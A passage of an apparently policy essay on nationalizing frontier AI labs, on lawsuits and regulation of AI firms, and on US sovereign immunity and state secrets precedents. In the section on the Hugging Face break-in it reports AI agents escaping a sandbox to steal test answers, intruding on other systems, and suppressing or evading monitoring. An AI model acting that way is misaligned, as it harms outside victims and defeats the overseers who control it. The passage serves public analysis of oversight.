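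Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". A former OpenAI researcher guessed that companies tolerate weak security because the government would at most give them "a slap on the wrist". Harris and Harris also say that labs prevent technical staff from speaking to officials and use policy teams to filter what the government hears. They want public money to pay for research on controlling very advanced AI, because such research earns companies little. Most of their witnesses are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the most serious claims.

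A state program might fix the leaks, but Harris and Harris admit that it would make oversight harder. Checks take time to build, and leaks would be so damaging that only a small group could know about major decisions. They propose several safeguards:

- Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, as in the chain of command for nuclear weapons.
- The oversight team would speak directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did.
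- Nobody could work alone with an AI that was very good at persuasion.
- The project could halt after a serious security breach, or if control or oversight looked likely to fail.

Harris and Harris leave open how many people must approve a decision, who checks those people for foreign influence, and how the leaders stay answerable to elected officials. On accountability, they mostly just state the aim that the project should answer to elected representatives as the military does. They also urge as much transparency as possible, because allies would then trust an American project more than a Chinese one. That is hard to reconcile with their demand for a small, closed group. Schneier and Sanders would instead publish the models, which would give China what Harris and Harris most want to protect.

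### Secret evidence and wartime exceptions

Critics reply that elections do little to control a secret program. Voters cannot punish a government for a failed safety test that they never hear about. A senator with a clearance may hear about it but be unable to tell voters why she opposes the program's budget.

Supporters can answer that private labs are secret too, as Ackerman complains. A state program would at least have people whose job is to inspect it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the defense secretary must send Congress twice-yearly reports from the department's inspector general, and must publish them within 60 days, leaving out the parts that would endanger national security. For an AI program, those parts would probably include most of what matters about a dangerous model, so the public might learn little more than that an audit took place. Evidence of how well inspectors and committees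 use such access would have to come from the history of other secret programs.

The program's existence would also be hard to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that rival governments would notice its electricity use. Citizens could then debate and vote on whether to have such a program, even if they could not judge how it was going.

Another reply is that a board created by statute may not survive a war, because it lasts only as long as Congress and the president respect the statute. The newsletter writer jhallard (2026), who has worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers when the stakes are high enough. A rule that requires a supermajority before training resumes would be an obvious target for a government threatened with defeat.

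Emergency powers also apply to private firms, but the government has to act against a firm openly enough for the firm to object, as the steel companies did in 1952. The government can give its own laboratory a new order in private.

The multilateral plans offer a better answer, because a kill switch in Tokyo or The Hague does not depend on American law. Forethought proposes the switches partly in case the United States takes full control of the data centers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also withhold chips or the machines that make them, though that would take effect slowly. These controls work only if the partners are willing to use them. Allies fighting the same war might be as reluctant as Washington to stop, and the engineers who run the American data centers would have time to look for a way around the switches.

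### Four questions

The disagreements in this debate come down to four questions.

1. **How far do outsiders constrain AI firms today?** Ackerman, Schneier and Sanders think they do very little, so the public would lose little if the state took over. Bostrom and Forethought's 2024 note put more trust in competition and company law. Karp's prediction of a wave of lawsuits also assumes that courts can hurt these companies.
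2. **Does each check keep its legal or economic basis in a state program?** A plaintiff needs a defendant who can be sued, and a customer needs somewhere else to buy. Karp thinks nationalization would stop the lawsuits. Kalash thinks a government can own shares and leave a company fully liable.
3. **Do public checks fill the gap?** Hastings-Woodhouse relies on a board, auditors and protected dissent, and Forethought on partner governments. Kokotajlo expects a president who has approved the project to side with its leaders when an engineer raises an alarm.
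4. **What have secret programs done in practice?** Schneier and Sanders cite the national laboratories as proof that public research works, while Hastings-Woodhouse and Kokotajlo cite the Manhattan Project as a warning about ignored scientists and an uninformed Congress. Inventions and wartime decisions reveal little about whether such programs admitted their accidents and corrected them.

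## Whether lawsuits, regulators, staff and the press have constrained AI companies

Since 2024, outsiders have pushed AI companies into changing their public chatbots. They have had much less effect on how the companies train and test models in private, where the most alarming failures of 2026 happened. A state program would mostly do this kind of private work. If outsiders have little effect on that work today, the public has less to lose from a state takeover than critics of nationalization suppose.

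The timing of a company's change is weak evidence of what caused it. The company may already have been working on a fix when someone sued, and companies seldom explain which pressure led them to act.

### Chatbot lawsuits and the changes that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, citing chat logs in which they said the chatbot validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its guardrails.

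Over the next few months, OpenAI gave parents alerts for conversations about self-harm and built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It added software that estimates users' ages and applies stricter safeguards to likely minors. It also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on replies to people in distress, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

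The Raine suit probably sped these changes up, but OpenAI was under other pressure too. Three weeks before the parents sued, it had added reminders to take breaks, following press reports about users with delusions. It also needed the goodwill of two state attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, who had spent months reviewing its plan to restructure. In a September letter about the Raine case and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the two wrote, "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

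Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since the suit, Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported. The restructuring then went ahead under an agreement with him. The family had supplied the facts, and the two officials could hold up the restructuring, which OpenAI badly wanted.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, gave up more. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. It attributed the decision to press reports and questions from regulators, without mentioning the lawsuits that had prompted much of the press coverage. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families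 on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended the search through company documents and left no verdict for other courts to follow.

State governments have since sued too, as the families did. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, which its attorney general called the first such suit by a state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints on October 13 and 14 alone, eight of them from attorneys general who coordinated their filings and share the same lawyers. They mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, and some want OpenAI to delete data about minors. Texas has also sued, and Konnath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From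 Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* that Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on November 17.

Nearly all of these cases concern what a chatbot wrote to a user. They give a company reason to be careful with the products it sells, but little with a model it never releases. Iowa is a partial exception, because its attorney general added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision.

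### Points of law that remain open

The families may still lose. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of their cases in February 2026, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the main legal questions will reach appeals courts by the end of the decade.

One question is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. American product liability law often lets an injured person recover for a defective design without proving that the maker was careless, but it covers only products. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". In Garcia's case, a federal judge treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product because her claims targeted particular design features. If California's courts rule that ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs could lose their product claims and have to rely on claims that are harder to prove, such as negligence.

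A plaintiff who wins that argument must still show what was wrong with the design, usually by comparing it with a safer one the maker could have used. Developers may reply that this test doesn't fit a language model, because its behavior comes from training and varies between conversations.

Causation is even harder to establish, because suicide and murder usually have several causes and a human being makes the final decision. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts may also have to decide causation separately for each death. In the Connecticut case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and both estates sued. In April 2026 Judge Richard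 Seeborg let the two cases continue side by side, partly because ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. The judge in Garcia's case let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Another possible defense is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs try to avoid it by suing over a chatbot's design rather than any particular message.

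An AI agent that breaks into someone's computers raises fewer of these difficulties. The victim's logs can prove the harm, and nobody would call the break-in protected speech. So the law is in some ways better suited to the kind of failure that worries safety researchers than to the cases now in court, provided the victim discovers the break-in and wants to sue.

### What the biggest cases cost

In the most expensive lawsuit so far, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, and the case covered nearly half a million works. Anthropic therefore faced a theoretical maximum of more than $70 billion, which gave it a strong reason to settle before trial. It also agreed to destroy the pirated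 files. But it had started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued, so it was already replacing the practice that led to the settlement.

A copyright owner can claim a fixed sum for each infringed book, but no statute sets a comparable sum for an unsafe test of an AI model. Someone worried about a badly contained model may have no injury to show until the model harms somebody.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI to enforce a promise about how it would behave. He had helped found it in 2015 and, by his own account, given it $38 million, and he accused it of deceiving him about its move from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure. In January 2026 the judge found ample evidence for a trial, as The Decoder's *Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heads to trial* reported. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Few other people would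 have had standing to bring such a case.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part.

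| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 28 | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report and OpenAI adds details |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a pause in some training |
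| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish an independent report |
| September 20 | A different OpenAI model reaches an outside chatbot during training |
| October 1 | Training of the most advanced models resumes |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack eight days after it ended, which is quick for a company admitting to a break-in. Hugging Face deserves much of the credit for that speed. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it detected and stopped the intrusion itself and went public before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had also noticed the activity. But by July 21 the public already knew that Hugging Face had been attacked and was investigating, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI.

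OpenAI took longer to give notice when victims had not gone public. In June its models got into non-public data on Australian government websites, in an incident that involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI did not notify Australia for months. Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack there, but the operator of a government portal may never notice an intruder who only reads data. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

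Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation after the breach, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a program that gives defenders access to its strongest cyber tools. Delangue also said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A victim that depends on the industry may prefer access and information to suing for damages.

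On July 21, OpenAI promised to share its findings once its investigation ended. Three days later, after security researchers and executives had demanded more, it committed to a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). Outside pressure probably made OpenAI's account fuller.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that test AI systems for dangerous behavior, then examined the agents' activity under conditions that OpenAI set. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators could examine only activity from June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. They also agreed not to study whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the report was good but barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

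### Laws that the attack did not trigger

SB 53, a California law meant for such events, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The duty to report covers little besides deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, and it excludes incidents during safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

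Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required companies to have yearly outside audits, be able to shut a model down, and report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of severe harm. That description fits the July attack fairly well. Newsom argued that the bill would give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the most expensive models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have caught the attack, though he said so while campaigning for Congress partly on the issue.

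SB 53, California's AI safety law, was a compromise. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes its gaps to lobbying by the technology industry. Lawmakers also cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. The lower fine is trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue.

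New York and Illinois have passed their own versions.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Illinois shortens its deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger, and its audits go in full to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. That would give Illinois officials a view inside AI laboratories that California officials lack, but not until 2028.

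*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the California approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives the government power to check their claims. The report accepts that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Checking has barely begun, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

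The attack did change the politics. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that it covers models still in training or testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On November 18 the state proposed new safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and powers to act in an emergency (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Neither OpenAI's request nor the state's proposals have become law yet.

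European regulators have stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a model off the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. European investigations of technology firms usually take longer than a year, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers firmly. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It can compel them to produce documents, but any penalty could take a long time.

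### California turns to older law

California's attorney general could not use the frontier law, so he turned to older statutes. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance (a danger to a whole community) and for breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He blamed the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, and called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate cyberattacks.

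California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to the worry about catastrophic risk, because it concerns unreleased models that acted against instructions. Bonta wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI develops and tests these models, and to make the company give up any profits from the conduct. The fines look small. He is asking for $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court could count far more violations if it looked at how many people OpenAI misled, but an order to change its testing would probably matter more than any fine.

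Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In August, 15 states had demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and members of Congress had asked for records with little success. The two nonprofits that OpenAI invited in seem to have seen more of its logs than the attorney general of its home state has. Bonta's lawsuit may change that, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents.

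OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got into other organizations' systems. Google DeepMind and xAI had reported no such incidents by late July, which could mean that they had none or that they did not disclose them. Bonta also relies heavily on what OpenAI published. He cites its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He would have had less evidence if OpenAI had published less. If lawsuits punish openness and the law does not require it, other labs may disclose less.

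No court has ruled on any of this.

### Staff and reporters

The clearest case of reporting that changed a company's behavior came in May 2024, when Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticize it, threatening to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Within days Altman apologized and the company released former staff from the agreements. Vox had the documents, the remedy was easy, and OpenAI needed to keep recruiting, so it had no good reason to resist.

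A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside experts, and to stop punishing people who went public when internal routes failed. California lawmakers took up part of the idea in SB 53, which protects some employees who report serious risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

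In 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for slower development. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September over the dangers of AI, months after the company's lead safeguards researcher had left. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that she left partly because of the risk of models hacking their way out of their infrastructure.

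It is hard to find a training run that a company stopped because of a letter or a resignation. OpenAI halted its most advanced training soon after *Pacing the Frontier*, but it had a specific incident to deal with. A resignation also removes someone who might have objected inside the company. Letters and resignations have mainly shown lawmakers and reporters that insiders were worried.

Reporters have been good at finding incidents that companies did not disclose. Reuters made the German website case public, and no reporting law had required OpenAI to disclose it. Reporters cannot inspect a laboratory, so they depend on staff, victims or court filings for leads.

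### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI has stopped work on some of its models several times since the summer. On July 20 it disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. There is no sign that an outsider complained first.

OpenAI's August pause had mixed causes. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence from its own tests that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. By then state officials, legislators and much of the industry were demanding answers. OpenAI did not cite this pressure as a reason, but it could not ignore it.

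In September, OpenAI's own monitoring caught a model in training that had exploited weak network filtering to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian report, says the monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. An automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days, had its own agents try to break out of the tightened environment, and fixed the flaws they found.

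So internal tests and monitoring triggered at least two of these pauses. Outside pressure still mattered, and the best evidence is the change in OpenAI's behavior. In May it saw irregular activity by its agents and, on Calvin's reading, "continued business as usual". Four months later it stopped most of its advanced training after a smaller incident. In between, a victim had gone public, outside investigators had published a report, and an attorney general had opened an inquiry. OpenAI's models had also become more capable, which would have justified more caution anyway, and the company has admitted that it should have reacted sooner to its containment failures. But public exposure probably made its managers take internal warnings more seriously.

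A state laboratory could install the same monitoring, but it might feel less pressure to act on an alarm, since a classified program could have kept the July attack secret unless the victim traced it.

Outsiders have also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

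### Weaker promises and new releases

While these pauses were making news, companies were loosening their general commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development when a model neared certain danger levels, KQED reported. A company that pauses for two weeks after an embarrassing incident still decides when to stop and when to restart. Outside rules would limit that freedom, and the companies have mostly avoided them.

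OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, with stronger safeguards and tight limits on the most dangerous cyber functions.

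OpenAI's supporters can say this check worked, since the company delayed the release and added protections first. Critics can answer that the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards sufficient and chose the date. Bonta opened his formal investigation the same month. No American law, including SB 53, required OpenAI to wait for outside approval.

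## Suing the state when it has immunity and secret evidence

California can sue OpenAI because a company has no immunity, and a judge can order the company to hand over its records. If a federal laboratory had lost control of the same agents, Hugging Face would have needed a statute allowing it to sue the government, and would have had to prove its case without any records that officials persuaded a court to keep secret. People hurt by explosions, plane crashes, nuclear tests and toxic smoke have faced both problems since the 1940s, and their cases established the law that would apply to victims of a secret AI program.

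### What Congress agreed to pay for

Before 1946, people injured by federal employees usually had to ask Congress for a private bill, a law that pays one person. Members introduced roughly 1,600 to 2,300 of these bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred passed. The Federal Tort Claims Act moved most such claims to the courts. It lets people sue the United States for an employee's negligence when a private person would be liable under the law of the place where it happened. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

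Several limits on the act matter for a military or secret program:

- **Discretionary functions.** Nobody can sue over a choice that the law leaves to an official's judgment, even if the official abused it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, explains that Congress did not want judges second-guessing policy through damage suits.
- **Combatant activities.** The government keeps its immunity for claims that arise from the combat activities of its forces in time of war.
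- **Foreign countries.** The act excludes claims that arise abroad. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied this to any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake behind it happened in the United States.
- **Service members.** In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that soldiers cannot sue for injuries that arise from their service. Congress has since let them ask the military to pay for medical malpractice, but they still cannot take those claims to court.

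Courts apply the discretionary-function exception in two steps, which come from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). A judge first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy required the employee to take a specific action. If the employee broke such a rule, the exception does not apply, because the employee had no choice. If the employee had a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that can be based on social, economic or political policy. If so, the government is immune.

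Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine as a baby. His family said that regulators had licensed it without test data their own rules required, and the Supreme Court let the claim proceed. In *Gaubert*, a shareholder in a failed savings bank sued over regulators' day-to-day supervision of the bank and lost. The Court said that routine decisions can also involve policy, and that an official need not have thought about policy when making them. By one count, government lawyers have since won with this discretionary function defense in about 76% of reported cases. Courts have accepted it even for a postal official's decision about where to put a mailbox.

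### Texas City and the Nevada tests

After the Second World War, the US Army converted old munitions plants to make fertilizer for Germany, Japan and Korea. The main ingredient, ammonium nitrate, was also used in explosives, but the paper sacks carried no warning that their contents could explode. On April 16, 1947, a ship carrying this fertilizer caught fire at Texas City, Texas, and exploded about an hour later. A second ship exploded that night. More than 560 people died and about 3,000 were hurt.

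Officials had received warnings. In January 1947 a railroad safety bureau wrote to the army about a boxcar fire and suggested packing the fertilizer at a lower temperature. Two plant commanders advised against this, because cooling would raise costs or slow production, and the army changed nothing. Another agency had earlier stopped tests of the fire and explosion risk partway through, against its laboratory's recommendation.

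About 300 claims, worth $200 million in total, depended on a test case brought by the family of Henry Dalehite. The trial judge found the government negligent and awarded the family $75,000. An appeals court reversed him, and in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal by four votes to three. The majority held that the discretionary-function exception covers the decision to start a program, the plans and specifications for it, and the subordinates who follow those plans. It therefore treated the packing temperature as a matter of official judgment. The majority added that the government does not owe damages merely because it does something extremely dangerous, although private firms sometimes do.

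Justice Robert Jackson dissented, writing that the majority had merely amended the old doctrine of royal immunity to read, "The King can do only little wrongs." He argued that a government that makes and ships fertilizer should bear the same liability as a private manufacturer, and that damage suits are among the law's best ways to encourage care in hazardous work.

The exception also defeated people who lived downwind of nuclear tests. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than 100 bombs above ground in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), a suit pending since 1979, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided 24 sample claims and found the government liable for nine. The evidence showed that officials had decided not to test local milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern"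 and had given radiation badges to only some residents.

The appeals court reversed the ruling on all nine in *Allen v. United States* (1987). Judge Logan accepted that the government could probably have made better plans, but the plaintiffs could not name any occasion when test-site staff had ignored a specific procedure. The safety plans were immune because they were policy decisions, and staff choices were also immune where the commission had left staff free to decide. An agency is therefore safer from lawsuits if it writes few binding safety rules.

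Other courts used the same exception to reject similar claims. In *Begay v. United States* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985), uranium miners sued because the government had not warned them of known dangers. In *Aragon v. United States* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1998), landowners blamed a New Mexico air base for polluting their wells.

Congress eventually paid some of the people who had lost in court. HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025) cites the 1955 Senate hearings on a bill to settle the Texas City claims. Congress passed a relief act that year, and the government paid roughly $17 million, less than a tenth of what the victims had claimed. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 included an apology and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests and later developed certain cancers, without requiring proof that fallout was the cause.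 The program lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it in 2025 with larger payments.

These laws helped people whom the courts had turned away, but the first fallout payments came about four decades after the first Nevada test. Both disasters were public, whereas victims of a secret accident would have to learn what had hurt them before they could lobby for a similar law.

### The accident report in the Reynolds case

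On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilians on board. The civilians' widows sued under the Tort Claims Act and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three crewmen who survived.

The Air Force refused. Its secretary claimed a privilege to withhold the papers because the plane had been on a secret mission. Its senior lawyer swore that releasing them would seriously hamper national security, but offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified. In September 1950 the trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the papers so he could decide whether they contained secrets. When it refused again, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages.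 An appeals court agreed.

The government won *United States v. Reynolds* in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1953. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not leave control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But he also held that if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, the judge should accept the government's secrecy claim without reading the papers, even in private. Vinson saw such a danger because the plane had carried secret equipment and the country was urgently rearming. He thought the widows should have questioned the survivors instead.

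The justices ruled without reading the report. Jackson, Hugo Black and Felix Frankfurter dissented, as they did three months later in the Texas City case. The widows could have returned to the trial court, but they settled for 75% of their original award, about $50,000 less, according to Inside the Air Force (2003).

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its accident records. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret electronic gear but gave no details about it, and the rest described the negligence that caused the crash. The plane had flown without heat shields that Air Force technical orders required. An employee has no discretion to ignore a specific order, so the withheld report contained the kind of fact that defeats the government's immunity today.

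The families tried to reopen the case by arguing that the Air Force had defrauded the courts. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), Judge Aldisert ruled against them. They had to show deliberate and egregious misconduct, and they could not do so if the Air Force's sworn statements had any reasonable truthful meaning. Aldisert found that they did, because the secretary's claim could cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. He also noted that the report named the squadron and said the mission needed a bomber able to fly at 20,000 feet or higher. He thought it nearly impossible to know, fifty years later, which details a Soviet spy would have wanted.

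The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006. Aldisert had found only that the Air Force might have told the truth, not that the report contained important secrets. The original trial judge could have settled that question in 1950 by reading the report.

### When a secret ends a case

The government still relies on *Reynolds* when it invokes the state secrets privilege. The head of the department that holds the information must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A private company cannot claim or waive it. Since 2009, Justice Department policy has also required the attorney general's approval and has barred officials from using the privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders cannot enforce that policy in court.

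How closely a judge examines the claim depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. If the need is great, the judge may read the documents in private, but once the judge accepts that they contain military secrets, no amount of need can get them released. Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, their report for Congress, describe three situations in which a successful claim usually ends the whole case:

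1. The plaintiff cannot make even a basic case without the secret evidence.
2. The government, or another defendant, needs the secret evidence to defend itself.
3. The secret is so central that any trial would risk revealing it.

In other cases, the judge removes the secret evidence and the suit continues. A separate, stricter rule, from an 1876 case about a Civil War spy's pay, bars suits whose whole subject is secret.

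In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), former workers and two widows said the Air Force had burned toxic waste in the open at a secret Nevada base, popularly known as Area 51, and that the smoke had made people ill. They sued under hazardous-waste law to force inspection and disclosure. An appeals court ended the main case because its whole subject was secret. It also accepted that an enemy might work out secrets from a "mosaic" of harmless-looking details. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base while the suits were pending, probably because of them, but President Bill Clinton exempted the results from public release, so the workers could not read them.

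In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men who said the CIA had flown them to other countries for torture sued the company that had allegedly planned the flights. The same appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five, before the company had answered the complaint. Much of the story was already public, but the majority believed the company could not defend itself without risking secrets. The judges suggested that the men might seek reparations from the government or a private bill from Congress, the clumsy remedy that the Tort Claims Act was supposed to replace.

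The Supreme Court strengthened the government's position twice in 2022. In one case, Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that Poland had cooperated with a secret CIA prison there, and a former Polish president had acknowledged it. The Court still blocked the testimony, reasoning that the contractors had helped design the interrogation program, so if they confirmed the prison's location, it would amount to the CIA confirming it. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that the events had long been declassified and that people had made films about them.

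In the other case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslim men in California said that the FBI had spied on them illegally. A surveillance statute requires judges to review secret surveillance records in private, and the men argued that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed because Congress had not said so in the statute. Elsea and Liu think the same reasoning would probably apply to similar statutes. If Congress wanted judges to examine the records of a secret AI program, it would have to state plainly that the privilege does not apply.

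### An accident at a secret AI laboratory

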